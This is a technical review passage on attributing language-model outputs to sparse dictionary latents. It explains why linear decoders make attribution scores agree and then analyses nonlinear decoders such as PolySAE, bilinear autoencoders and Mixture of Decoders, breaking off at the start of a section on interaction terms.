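# Feature attribution and circuit tracing through nonlinear dictionary decoders

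## What does a linear decoder give to attribution and circuit tracing?

Feature attribution divides a neural network's output among the internal variables that produced it, assigning each a number for its share. Circuit tracing applies the same idea inside the network, linking these variables into a graph that runs from the input to the output. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain in human terms how trained networks arrive at their results.

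In much recent work on language models, the variables come from a *sparse dictionary*, a small auxiliary network that re-expresses the model's internal numbers as a few active components. The dictionary's last part, the decoder, converts these components back into the model's numbers, usually by adding up one fixed direction per component. Much of the simplicity of current methods comes from this sum. As of October 2026, there were no known published attribution graphs traced through any other kind of decoder, so conclusions about that case have to be derived from the definitions and checked against experiments on related problems.

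### Activations and dictionaries

An *activation* is the vector that a network computes at one place for one input. A transformer, the design behind most language models, keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each token, and both add their results back to the stream. The individual entries of these vectors, called neurons, tend to respond to many unrelated things. One common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and spreads each concept over many of them.

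A sparse dictionary is an attempt to undo the spreading. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for circuit tracing, give a definition that covers the common types. The encoder multiplies an activation h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function f:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

Each coordinate of z is a *latent*, which is zero on most inputs and positive on the rest. A latent that people can read as a concept is a *feature*, though many papers use that word for every latent. The function f is often ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero, or JumpReLU, which also removes positive values below a threshold. A third choice, TopK, keeps only the k largest values. The decoder then forms

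x̂ = b + Σ z_i d_i

where b is a bias and d_i, the decoder direction of latent i, is a column of the decoder matrix. A decoder of this form is a *linear decoder*. Training pushes x̂ towards a target activation x while keeping the number of active latents small. The gap that remains, ε = x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

The two main types of dictionary differ in their target, the activation they are trained to predict. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) reconstructs its input activation, while a *transcoder* takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents the two side by side, and the equations differ only in the target. The difference matters a lot for circuits because an SAE on the MLP's output leaves the MLP's nonlinearity between earlier and later latents, while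 a transcoder replaces the MLP, including its nonlinearity.

### Scoring a latent

Every attribution explains a single number, called the *readout*. The readout can be an output logit, which is the score of a candidate next token before the model converts scores into probabilities. It can also be the pre-activation of a later latent, which is the value the later encoder computes just before applying f. We write the readout as r(z), a function of the code z.

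*Zero ablation* sets one latent to zero, leaves the others unchanged, recomputes the readout and measures how much it drops. This measures the latent's causal effect directly, but it requires a forward pass for every active latent, which Hanna and colleagues describe as computationally demanding even for small models.

*Gradient-times-activation* estimates the ablation effect to first order, with less compute than ablating each latent. It multiplies the latent's activation by the derivative of the readout, z_i ∂r/∂z_i, and a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all latents. The estimate extrapolates linearly to z_i = 0 using the slope at the actual code.

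*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point by an average. Choose a baseline code z⁰, often all zeros, and move in a straight line from there to z:

IG_i = (z_i − z⁰_i) ∫₀¹ ∂r/∂z_i (z⁰ + α(z − z⁰)) dα

These scores have a property called *completeness*: they sum to the readout minus its value at the baseline. The proof is short. By the chain rule, the readout changes with α at the rate Σ (z_i − z⁰_i) ∂r/∂z_i. Integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives r(z) − r(z⁰), and integrating it term by term gives the sum of the scores. Nothing in the argument requires the readout to be linear. The other two scores carry no such guarantee. (The circuit literature also uses "completeness" for other quantities, such as how little of a behaviour survives once the circuit is gone.)

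Now let the decoder be linear and let the readout be linear in the reconstruction, r = w·x̂ for some fixed vector w. Then r(z) = w·b + Σ z_j (w·d_j), and the three scores follow directly from their definitions, with zero as the baseline:

Zero ablation: r(z) − r(z with z_i = 0) = z_i (w·d_i)

Gradient-times-activation: z_i ∂r/∂z_i = z_i (w·d_i)

Integrated gradients: z_i ∫₀¹ (w·d_i) dα = z_i (w·d_i)

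All three agree, and their values sum over the latents to r(z) − w·b, the readout minus its value when no latent is active. The order of removal doesn't matter either. Removing latent i lowers the readout by z_i (w·d_i) regardless of which other latents have already been set to zero, because no other latent appears in that expression.

For example, take a two-dimensional activation with b = (1, 0), d_1 = (1, 0) and d_2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the readout vector w = (1, 3). Then w·b = 1, w·d_1 = 1 and w·d_2 = 3. For the code z = (3, 2), the reconstruction is (5.2, 1.6) and the readout is 10. The first latent's score is 3, the second's is 6, and the bias contributes the remaining 1. Removing the first latent lowers the readout by 3 and removing the second lowers it by 6, whichever is removed first. The readout goes from 10 to 7 to 1 if the first latent is removed first, and from 10 to 4 to 1 if the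 second is.

The agreement needs both conditions. If the readout comes after an MLP, r is a nonlinear function of x̂, and the scores can differ even though the decoder is a plain sum. One of the two main circuit methods estimates the scores despite this nonlinearity, while the other rearranges the model until the relevant paths are linear.

### Sparse feature circuits

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits from SAE latents. Wherever there is an SAE, the method replaces the activation x with x̂ + ε, the SAE's reconstruction plus its error. This leaves the activation unchanged but makes the latents and the error separate variables, each of which can receive a score. Dropping the error would change the model's behaviour and hide whatever the SAE had failed to capture. In the small model Pythia-70M, the errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance, according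 to the paper's 2024 preprint.

The researchers next choose a metric and a pair of inputs. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the metric could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". They run both inputs and ask how the metric on the first would change if one node took the value it has on the second. If they have only one input, they set the node to zero instead. They subtract the old metric from the new one, so their effect has the opposite sign to the drop defined above. Measuring this effect for every node would take too long, so they estimate it, either from the gradient or by integrated gradients with ten steps between the node's two values. They then average the estimates over a dataset and discard nodes whose effect is smaller than a threshold.

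The estimate for an edge is similarly the product of the change in the upstream node, the derivative of the downstream node with respect to the upstream node, and the derivative of the metric with respect to the downstream node. Part of the influence between residual-stream nodes in successive layers passes through attention and MLP nodes that the graph already contains. Marks and colleagues subtract the products of derivatives along those paths so that they don't count any influence twice.

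The preprint's appendix uses the linear decoder in one line, which applies the chain rule to show that the derivative of the metric with respect to a latent is the gradient at x dotted with the decoder direction d_i. The same gradient vector can therefore be used for every latent in the dictionary, with one dot product each. The derivative with respect to the error term is the gradient vector itself. If the software computes the error as x − x̂ and differentiates through it, each latent's contribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its gradient is exactly zero. Treating the error as a constant when computing latent gradients avoids this problem.

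The resulting circuits can be small. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of that of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. Circuits built from neurons needed roughly 1,500 and 50,000 nodes to account for half the performance. This comparison somewhat overstates the SAEs' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. The scores are also estimates, because the later layers between the decoder and the metric are nonlinear, even though the decoder is linear. Plain gradients understated the effects of nodes in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients in their experiments.

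### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the derivative exact. It uses transcoders, which remove the MLP nonlinearity from the path between one latent and another, and holds the other nonlinearities constant. Its transcoders are *cross-layer*, meaning that a latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder direction for each. The decoder still sums the latents' contributions. Ordinary per-layer transcoders also work, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes the simpler procedure for them.

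The first stage builds a *local replacement model*, a copy of the network for one prompt. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders and adds back each transcoder's reconstruction error on that prompt. It also holds the attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on earlier tokens) and the denominators of the normalisation layers fixed at their values on that prompt. The copy produces exactly the same outputs as the original network on that prompt, but the stored errors and patterns would be wrong for any other.

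The graph for the prompt has four kinds of node: active latents, token embeddings, reconstruction errors and output logits. An edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

A_st = a_s Σ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ e_t

Here a_s is the activation of the source, d_s,ℓ is its decoder direction for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of the target. The sum runs over the layers between the two. J_ℓ is a frozen Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream where the target takes its input with respect to the residual stream where the source adds its output. Because the nonlinear parts are held constant, J_ℓ is a sum over paths. Each step of a path either leaves the vector unchanged in the residual stream or carries it to another token through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by the recorded attention weight and by its fixed output–value matrix.

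In practice, the software injects the target's encoder vector as a gradient and runs one backward pass, blocking derivatives at the transcoder latents so that only direct influence counts. If the target is a logit, the injected vector is instead the token's row of the output matrix minus the average row. The software then takes the dot product of the gradient at each earlier location with the vector each node adds there. For a latent, that vector is its activation times its decoder direction, and for an embedding or an error, it is the node's own vector. One pass yields all the edges into one target. The full graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. By default, pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

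A small research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph for this prompt contains a path from each of the last three words. Latents for each word feed latents that promote its first letter in the right position, and these feed both the logit and latents for the whole acronym.

Apart from constant bias terms, the edges into a latent sum to its pre-activation. This is the linear result of the previous pages applied to each node, with the later encoder vector, carried back through J, as w. Ge and colleagues prove that, for the whole graph, the value of the output node equals the sum of the attribution scores of all the leaves (the nodes with no incoming edges). This follows by repeated substitution, because an active latent equals the sum of its inputs, each active input equals the sum of its own inputs, and so on down to the leaves. They can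 therefore calculate how much of an output a pruned circuit accounts for without running the model again.

A linear decoder also simplifies interventions. To test a claim about a latent, Hanna and Ameisen change its activation and add the decoded difference, W_dec(z′ − z), to the MLP's output. Switching off a single latent adds −z_i d_i, whatever other latents are active. The edge and the experiment that tests it therefore use the same vector. The edges are exact for the local replacement model, but how well that model matches the original under such a change has to be measured.

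### Reading a circuit from its weights

Attribution graphs describe one prompt at a time. The form of the edge makes something more general possible. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, crediting Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), write the direct edge between two transcoder latents as a product of two factors:

activation of the source × (decoder direction of the source · encoder vector of the target)

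The first factor depends on the input, while the second, the *virtual weight* from source to target, depends only on trained parameters. For cross-layer transcoders, the single decoder direction is replaced by the sum of the source's decoder directions over the layers in between. In the small example, suppose that w is the encoder vector of a later latent. The virtual weights are then 1 and 3 on every prompt. The edges are 3 and 6 on a prompt with the code (3, 2), and 1 and 12 on a prompt with the code (1, 4).

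This separation lets us read a circuit from weights. The derivative of x̂ with respect to z_s is the constant vector d_s, so we can calculate the strength of the connection once, without a prompt, and it holds wherever the source is active. Ge and colleagues call this edge invariance and use it to explain why the ReLU inside a transcoder is acceptable when the nonlinearity inside an MLP was the obstacle. If a latent was the main contributor to a later latent on one input, it will probably activate that later latent again on another input, unless new inhibiting latents have appeared. The strength of a connection through the original MLP is only a local slope, which can change with the input.

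The clearest evidence that virtual weights can be informative comes from arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues took all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the latents active on at least ten of them. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the virtual weights among these latents made sense. For example, latents for particular operands fed a "lookup table" latent for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which in turn fed latents for sums ending in 5. Golimblevskaia and colleagues later built WeightLens, which describes latents from their weights without a text corpus or a second language model to write the explanations. It treats only unusually large connections as meaningful, then checks each candidate token by running the model on it.

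The check is needed because all latents share the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference, and many of the strongest virtual weights they inspected had no evident meaning. One way to deal with interference is to restrict the analysis to a narrow domain, as with addition. Another is to multiply each weight by statistics on how often the two latents are active together, although this can favour connections whose underlying weight is tiny.

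The invariance has limits even without interference. The virtual weight covers only the path that stays at one token. Influence that travels through attention also depends on the attention pattern, which changes from prompt to prompt. If the target takes its input after a normalisation layer, the denominator also rescales the weight. This factor is the same for all sources that reach a given target by the direct path, so it doesn't change their relative strengths.

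### Nonlinearities that a linear decoder leaves in place

Parts of the model remain nonlinear even with a linear decoder. Attention patterns come from a product of two residual-stream vectors followed by a softmax, the function that turns scores into positive weights adding up to one. Ge and colleagues expand the score before the softmax into terms, one for each *pair* of latents across the two tokens. A latent's contribution to the score therefore depends on which latents are active at the other token. Attribution graphs omit this dependence by holding the attention pattern constant, which can be a serious omission. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction but does not show why attention went to that token. Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing scores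 to pairs of latents and note that the number of pairs grows quadratically. Normalisation denominators, which depend on the whole residual vector at a token, are also held constant, so the graph does not explain them either.

The encoder is also nonlinear, and the method does not freeze any part of it. Edges add up to a latent's pre-activation, and ReLU or JumpReLU then determines whether the latent is active. With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the other latents, because an increase in one can push another out of the selected set. The direct effect of one latent on a later latent's pre-activation is linear, but an effect that passes through an intermediate latent can stop abruptly when that latent falls below its threshold.

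With a linear decoder, inputs combine at the encoder's threshold, so a combination that matters to later latents shows up as a node in the graph, where a researcher can inspect it and switch it off. The addition circuit is an example. When a latent takes its input directly from the two operands, its pre-activation is a sum of one part for each operand. If such a latent is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, because the two pairs of pre-activations have the same total. No single latent of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in general. The network needs intermediate latents that respond to particular combinations, and Ameisen and colleagues identify the lookup table latents as that step. A nonlinear decoder also lets latents combine after the encoder and before the next edge begins, where the edge formula assumes a plain sum.

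## Which decoders are no longer a sum of feature directions?

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a plain sum of feature directions handles compound concepts poorly. For "Starbucks", a linear decoder with one latent for "star" and another for "coffee" can only combine those two directions. If the network represents the company along a third direction, the dictionary needs a separate latent for it, and that latent doesn't show that the concept has parts. They make the same argument about "administrators", which means more than its stem plus its suffix, and about idioms such as "kick the bucket".

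Other concepts vary continuously and seem to lie on curves or surfaces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that vary one thing at a time, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour, and projected the activations of Llama 3.1-8B onto their main directions of variation. The days formed a cycle and the colours lay on a paraboloid. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples changed the model's output probabilities gradually, so the model appears to use this shape.

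A latent with one fixed direction covers only a ray, so an ordinary SAE has to spread a curve over several latents. Bhalla and colleagues found that some of these latents respond to narrow stretches of the curve, while others overlap redundantly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trains SAEs on points of a circle and warns that as a dictionary grows, it may use ever more latents to cover such shapes, leaving fewer for rarer features.

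### Nonlinear and non-additive

Designs that respond to these problems differ in what they do to the sum, and the cost to attribution depends on that difference. An *additive decoder* has the form

x̂ = b + Σ g_i(z_i)

where each g_i is a function of one latent, possibly curved, with g_i(0) = 0. A linear decoder is the special case g_i(z_i) = z_i d_i. An additive decoder can therefore be nonlinear, and the latents still don't affect each other's contributions.

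To find out whether two latents interact, hold all the others fixed and compare four reconstructions:

x̂(z_i, z_j) − x̂(z_i, 0) − x̂(0, z_j) + x̂(0, 0)

The *interaction term* is the part of two latents' joint effect that disappears when either latent is zero. It is zero for every additive decoder, even if each latent's contribution is nonlinear. Linearity in a single latent is a separate property, which holds if doubling that latent while the others stay fixed doubles its contribution.

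The small example from the previous section shows that a decoder can have either property without the other. There, with w = (1, 3), the readout was 1 + z_1 + 3z_2, or 10 at the code (3, 2). Now add a product term z_1 z_2 c to the decoder, with c = (−0.5, 0.5). Since w·c = 1, the readout becomes

r = 1 + z_1 + 3z_2 + z_1 z_2

which is 16 at the same code. It is 4 with only the first latent active, 7 with only the second and 1 with neither, so the interaction term is 16 − 4 − 7 + 1 = 6. Yet with either latent fixed, the readout is a straight line in the other. This decoder is linear in each latent but not additive.

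For the opposite case, drop the product and replace z_2 d_2 by ½z_2² d_2. The readout is then

r = 1 + z_1 + 1.5z_2²

The readout is 10, 4, 7 and 1 at the four codes, so the interaction term is zero. Removing the second latent lowers the readout by 6, as it did with the linear decoder. But the slope at z_2 = 2 is now 6 instead of 3, so gradient-times-activation gives the latent a score of 12.

An additive decoder thus makes some scores wrong, but the correct scores are still well defined. As long as the readout is linear in x̂, latent i contributes w·g_i(z_i), regardless of which latents are removed before it. Zero ablation measures this contribution directly, and integrated gradients from a zero baseline also recover it, because z_i ∫₀¹ w·g_i′(αz_i) dα = w·g_i(z_i). In contrast, the 6 units in the product example exist only because both latents are active, and more precision can't determine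 which latent they belong to.

### PolySAE and the multiplication of latents

PolySAE, short for Polynomial Sparse Autoencoder, is the most fully developed dictionary with product terms. Koromilas and colleagues kept the encoder of an ordinary SAE so that each latent would still correspond to a direction in activation space. They changed only the decoder:

x̂ = b + y₁ + λ₂y₂ + λ₃y₃

y₁ is linear in the code, y₂ contains products of two activations, and y₃ contains products of three. The coefficients λ₂ and λ₃ are learned, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

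A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, too many for each to have a vector of its own. PolySAE therefore multiplies the code by a matrix U to obtain a shorter vector, p = Uᵀz, and takes powers of its entries:

y₁ = C₁ (p_1, …, p_R₁)

y₂ = C₂ (p_1², …, p_R₂²)

y₃ = C₃ (p_1³, …, p_R₃³)

The matrices C₁, C₂ and C₃ turn the results into activation vectors. All three orders share the same U, whose columns are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length one). Training restores this property after every gradient step. On GPT-2 Small, the ranks R₁, R₂ and R₃ are 768, 64 and 64. The activations have 768 entries, so the linear part is as flexible as an ordinary decoder, while the products pass through 64 shared channels. The additions enlarge the whole dictionary by about 3%.

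The products of latents come from squaring a sum. Each p_r is Σ U_ir z_i, so p_r² contains U_ir U_jr z_i z_j for every pair i, j. Collecting the terms gives

x̂ = b + Σ z_i A_i + λ₂ Σ z_i z_j B_ij + λ₃ Σ z_i z_j z_k Γ_ijk

where the sums run over all latents, all ordered pairs and all ordered triples. The vector A_i plays the part of the old decoder direction. B_ij is the sum over the 64 channels of U_ir U_jr times column r of C₂, and Γ_ijk is the corresponding sum for three latents. Koromilas and colleagues describe these as implied dictionaries over pairs and triples. The software never has to store them, but one can calculate any entry from the trained weights.

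Several consequences follow from this expansion. The sums include the cases where the indices coincide, so a latent that is active alone contributes

z_i A_i + λ₂ z_i² B_ii + λ₃ z_i³ Γ_iii

which is a curve in its activation. PolySAE is therefore neither additive nor linear in each latent, unlike the product example above. Nor does the pair dictionary contain everything that two latents do together. If only i and j are active, their interaction term is

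2λ₂ z_i z_j B_ij + 3λ₃ (z_i² z_j Γ_iij + z_i z_j² Γ_ijj)

and the second part comes from the dictionary over triples.

With 64 latents active there are 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, and the formula doesn't make their interactions sparse. A pair's interaction is zero only if its weights in the 64 channels are zero or happen to cancel. Pairs also can't have independent interaction vectors, because those vectors are all combinations of the same 64 columns of C₂. An analysis based on PolySAE would presumably have to leave out small interactions, much as attribution graphs omit small edges.

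In the Starbucks example, the product of "star" and "coffee" is present whenever both latents are active, whether a text names the company or describes a star drawn in the foam of a coffee. No decoder can distinguish these cases if the code is the same in both, since the reconstruction depends only on the code. Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear model cannot distinguish the composition of two features from their mere co-occurrence, but this limit also applies to nonlinear decoders. The product term does let the two latents together produce a direction that no rescaling of their sum could produce.

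### How PolySAE compares with ordinary SAEs

Koromilas and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on activations from GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. They used three rules for choosing active latents: TopK, BatchTopK (which applies the limit across a batch of inputs) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size). Each dictionary had 16,384 latents and a sparsity level of K = 64. Training used 500 million tokens, or 300 million for GPT-2 Small.

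The main comparison used probes, small classifiers trained to predict a label from the code. The six tasks included recognising the language of a text, the topic of a news article and the occupation in a biography. For each task, the researchers picked the latent whose mean activation differed most between the classes and trained a logistic regression on that latent alone. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision and recall.

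PolySAE had a higher mean F1 in all 12 combinations of model and rule, by about 8 percentage points on average. The gains averaged nearly 12 points on GPT-2 Small but just over 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. With TopK on Gemma, mean F1 rose only from 67.7 to 68.4, and F1 fell on two of the six tasks.

Reconstruction error was similar. As rounded in the paper's table, PolySAE's error was lower in three combinations, equal in two and higher in seven. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the reconstructions, the share of the model's performance that was preserved differed by at most 0.003 between the two kinds of SAE. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero would always let a PolySAE match an ordinary SAE on its training data, so the slightly higher errors presumably come from the training process. Still, the terms that break additivity did not make reconstruction more accurate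 at this level of sparsity.

PolySAE's product terms may improve its latents. A probe uses only the code, so the decoder can affect its score only by changing what the encoder learns. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the product terms absorb variation due to context, leaving each latent more focused on one meaning. That would be useful for circuit tracing, where each node is a single latent. With TopK, however, the advantage shrinks or reverses when the probe uses five latents instead of one. Adding the paper's reported F1 gains for five latents to the original scores cuts PolySAE's lead on GPT-2 Small from 10.8 points to 2.4, and puts the ordinary SAE 7 points ahead on Gemma-2-2B.

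The constraints on the decoder seem worthwhile. On GPT-2 Small, a polynomial decoder with a shared projection but no rank limit had 37.7 million parameters and an F1 of 76.0. Limiting the rank reduced the parameters to 13.3 million and F1 to 75.0. Making the columns of U orthonormal raised F1 to 77.9.

### Curved concepts and additive decoders

An additive decoder with curved parts looks like the natural design for days of the week. One latent would stand for the weekday, and its value would determine the position on the circle. Bhalla and colleagues use roughly this idea as a working model of activations. In their "additive mixture of manifolds", each activation is a sum of a few points, each from its own curve or surface. No known published dictionary learns one curve per latent.

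One difficulty is that a sparse latent already uses the value zero to mean that the concept is absent. Suppose that latent i traces a circle of radius ρ around the origin of some plane:

g_i(z_i) = ρ (cos z_i, sin z_i) for z_i > 0, and g_i(0) = 0

The contribution then jumps by ρ as soon as the latent switches on. This jump would interfere with integrated gradients, which rely on the readout changing smoothly along the path. Making the circle pass through the origin would avoid the jump, but then one day of the week would contribute zero, the same as when no day is represented.

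Using a small group of latents for each concept avoids the problem. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, separate the question of which concepts are present from the question of where each lies on its curve. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the code into blocks of a few signed coordinates and reconstruct the activation as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where z_g holds the coordinates of block g and the rows of D_g are its directions. In two of the three versions, only the k blocks with the largest norms stay active. As *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) points out, a whole colour circle can then switch on as one unit.

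This decoder is still linear. It only has to supply the plane, and the coordinates trace the curve within it by varying together, for example as (cos θ, sin θ). Fel and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic activations built from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. The best-matching blocks explained 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, compared with 99% for an ideal method and about 53% for an ordinary TopK SAE.

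When the readout is linear in x̂, the three attribution scores from the previous section still agree on every coordinate. But the individual coordinates mean little, because rotating the axes inside a block and rotating the code to match leaves the reconstruction unchanged. This rotation changes the coordinates' scores but not their total, w·(z_g D_g), so it makes sense to give the block one score. Curved concepts are therefore a weaker reason to abandon the linear decoder than they first appear, if a node in the graph can have several dimensions.

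### Units whose output vector varies with the input

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, let the direction itself change with the input. Their Mixture of Decoders imitates an MLP layer, as a transcoder does. It replaces single directions with a large number of "experts", each a linear map of its own:

x̂ = Σ a_n W_nᵀ h

The coefficients a_n come from a sparse gate, and only a few are nonzero for any token. The vector h contains ordinary hidden units, most of them active at once. Both a_n and h depend on the layer's input.

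Storing every W_n separately would take about 50 billion parameters for one layer of GPT-2 Small. The design avoids this by building each expert from a shared matrix D and a vector c_n of its own. The contribution of expert n is

a_n (c_n ∗ Dᵀh)

where ∗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Every expert therefore starts from the same vector Dᵀh and rescales its entries in a different way. Oldfield and colleagues prove that, provided c_n has no zero entries, W_n has the same rank as D. An expert can thus produce outputs in as many dimensions as D allows, whereas a transcoder with K active latents can only produce combinations of K fixed directions.

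Across 108 trained layers in four models of up to 3 billion parameters, the Mixture of Decoders was more accurate than the other design at the same sparsity and parameter count. Its experts remained competitive on 34 probing and steering tasks.

This decoder counts as additive if h is held fixed at its value for the current input. The experts' contributions then add up, each proportional to its coefficient, and a linear readout splits exactly into the terms a_n w·(c_n ∗ Dᵀh). The split in an attribution graph is likewise exact only because attention patterns are held fixed. In this decoder, though, the vector that multiplies a_n changes with the input, so an expert has no fixed virtual weight to a later latent. If an earlier latent changes both a_n and h, their changes multiply, and the decoder behaves like one with product terms.

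### Linear in a larger space

Bilinear autoencoders keep the sum and change what it reconstructs. Their target is the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries of the activation x. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, describe a first version in which each latent is the product of two linear measurements of x. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, generalise it. Each latent has a symmetric matrix W_i, and the encoder and decoder are

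z_i = xᵀ W_i x

X̂ = Σ z_i W_i

The decoder is linear in the latents, but the latents are quadratic in x. In the simplest version, W_i = w_i w_iᵀ and z_i = (w_i·x)², which measures how strongly x points along w_i in either direction. Adding several such matrices gives a composite latent. A rank-two matrix can capture any curve within a plane, including a circle, and a rank-three matrix can capture a sphere.

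Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latents on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. Unrestricted quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error, composites built from a few shared directions came second, and single-direction latents had the highest. Unrestricted latents are harder to inspect than composites because they used many more dimensions, while most composites needed no more than about five. Unlike in an ordinary SAE, latents can be negative, and sparsity comes from a training penalty that makes each latent vary selectively rather than from a threshold.

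How well attribution works depends on the readout. Take the squared readout (w·x)², which equals wᵀ(xxᵀ)w. Replacing xxᵀ by its reconstruction gives

wᵀX̂w = Σ z_i (wᵀW_i w)

This has the same form as the result for a linear decoder, with wᵀW_i w in place of w·d_i. All three scores agree, and they add up to the reconstructed readout.

For example, let w = (1, 3) and x = (2, 1), so that w·x = 5 and the squared readout is 25. The matrix xxᵀ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and 2 in both off-diagonal positions. Suppose a decoder has three matrices W_i, one for the first diagonal entry, one for the second and one for the two off-diagonal entries together. Their coefficients are 4, 1 and 2, and the values of wᵀW_i w are 1, 9 and 6. The contributions are therefore 4, 9 and 12, which add up to 25.

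The same argument applies to any readout that is quadratic in x, such as the squared length of the activation. A bilinear dictionary could therefore divide this squared length among its latents. The denominators of many normalisation layers depend on it, but attribution graphs hold it fixed.

A linear readout cannot be split among the latents in this way. Replacing x by −x changes w·x from 5 to −5 but leaves xxᵀ, and therefore every latent, the same. The code therefore determines the absolute value of w·x but not its sign. That absolute value is the square root of the sum above, and a square root does not split into one part per latent. Appending a constant 1 to x before forming the matrix would remove the ambiguity, since one column would then contain x itself, but the published target is xxᵀ. This seriously restricts circuit tracing, where the usual readouts are linear in the activation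 apart from normalisation.

Building a replacement model is also difficult because, as Dooms and Gauderis note, the reconstructed matrix X̂ is generally not the product of a vector with itself, so it doesn't correspond to any single activation to pass to the next layer. One could use the leading eigenvector of X̂, but it is a nonlinear function of all the latents together, and its sign is still undetermined. Dooms and colleagues leave experiments that ablate the latents to future work.

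### Decoders with several layers

The most flexible option is to make the decoder a neural network with hidden layers. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compares autoencoders in which the encoder, the decoder, both or neither are linear. A linear decoder with d latents can reconstruct the data perfectly only if they lie in a flat d-dimensional space, and the versions with linear decoders consistently had higher errors. A linear encoder did less harm in every test case, although it has difficulty with shapes such as a rolled-up sheet, whose layers overlap in any flat projection. These autoencoders have only a few latents, so the result doesn't transfer directly to sparse dictionaries, which can approximate a curve by using more latents.

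Sparse versions also exist. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a sparse autoencoder with a variational autoencoder, a related design that learns a probability distribution over codes. On data that included images and language-model activations, the combined model produced sparser codes without losing reconstruction quality.

The difficulty for attribution is that a hidden unit can combine latents in ways that no fixed list of coefficients describes. Imagine that a decoder contains the unit

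ReLU(z_1 + z_2 − 4)

At the code (3, 2), the unit has the value 1 with both latents and 0 with either alone, so the interaction term is 1. At (1, 2), the unit is off, so there is no interaction. At (5, 2), the unit has the value 3 with both latents and 1 with only the first, and the interaction term is 2. A third latent feeding the same unit could change all of these numbers.

One can still measure the interaction of two latents on a particular input by running the decoder four times, as in the definition. But the result holds only for that code, and larger groups of latents may have interactions that don't show up in pairs. PolySAE has no interactions beyond triples, whereas a multilayer decoder with 64 active latents has 2⁶⁴ subsets to consider, about 18 quintillion.

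| Decoder | Additive across latents? | Linear in each latent? | Can interactions be computed from weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products of latents (PolySAE) | No | No, because it includes squares and cubes; a decoder with only products of different latents would be | Yes, as coefficients for every pair and triple, which the activations then multiply |
| Curved parts, one per latent | Yes | No | There are none in the reconstruction |
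| Input-dependent directions (Mixture of Decoders) | Only with the hidden units held fixed | Yes, in each expert's coefficient, with the hidden units held fixed | None between experts with the hidden units held fixed; otherwise they depend on the input |
| Linear in a larger space (bilinear autoencoders) | Yes for xxᵀ and quadratic readouts; no for x | Yes for xxᵀ and quadratic readouts; no for x | There are none for quadratic readouts; linear readouts also need a sign that the code lacks |
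| Several layers | Generally no | Generally no | Not in general; one has to run the decoder on a particular code |

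## What do gradient-times-activation and integrated gradients report when latents interact?

PolySAE is the easiest of these decoders to analyse because its reconstruction is a polynomial in the latents. Koromilas and colleagues note that a latent's contribution therefore depends on which other latents are active. Attribution still has to give each latent a single number. No known publication works out what that number includes for a dictionary with a polynomial decoder, so the answer has to come from the definitions of the scores and general results on polynomials.

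### Interactions count as often as their degree

Take a readout that is linear in the reconstruction, r = w·x̂, and sort its terms by degree, the number of activations multiplied together:

r(z) = m₀ + m₁(z) + m₂(z) + m₃(z)

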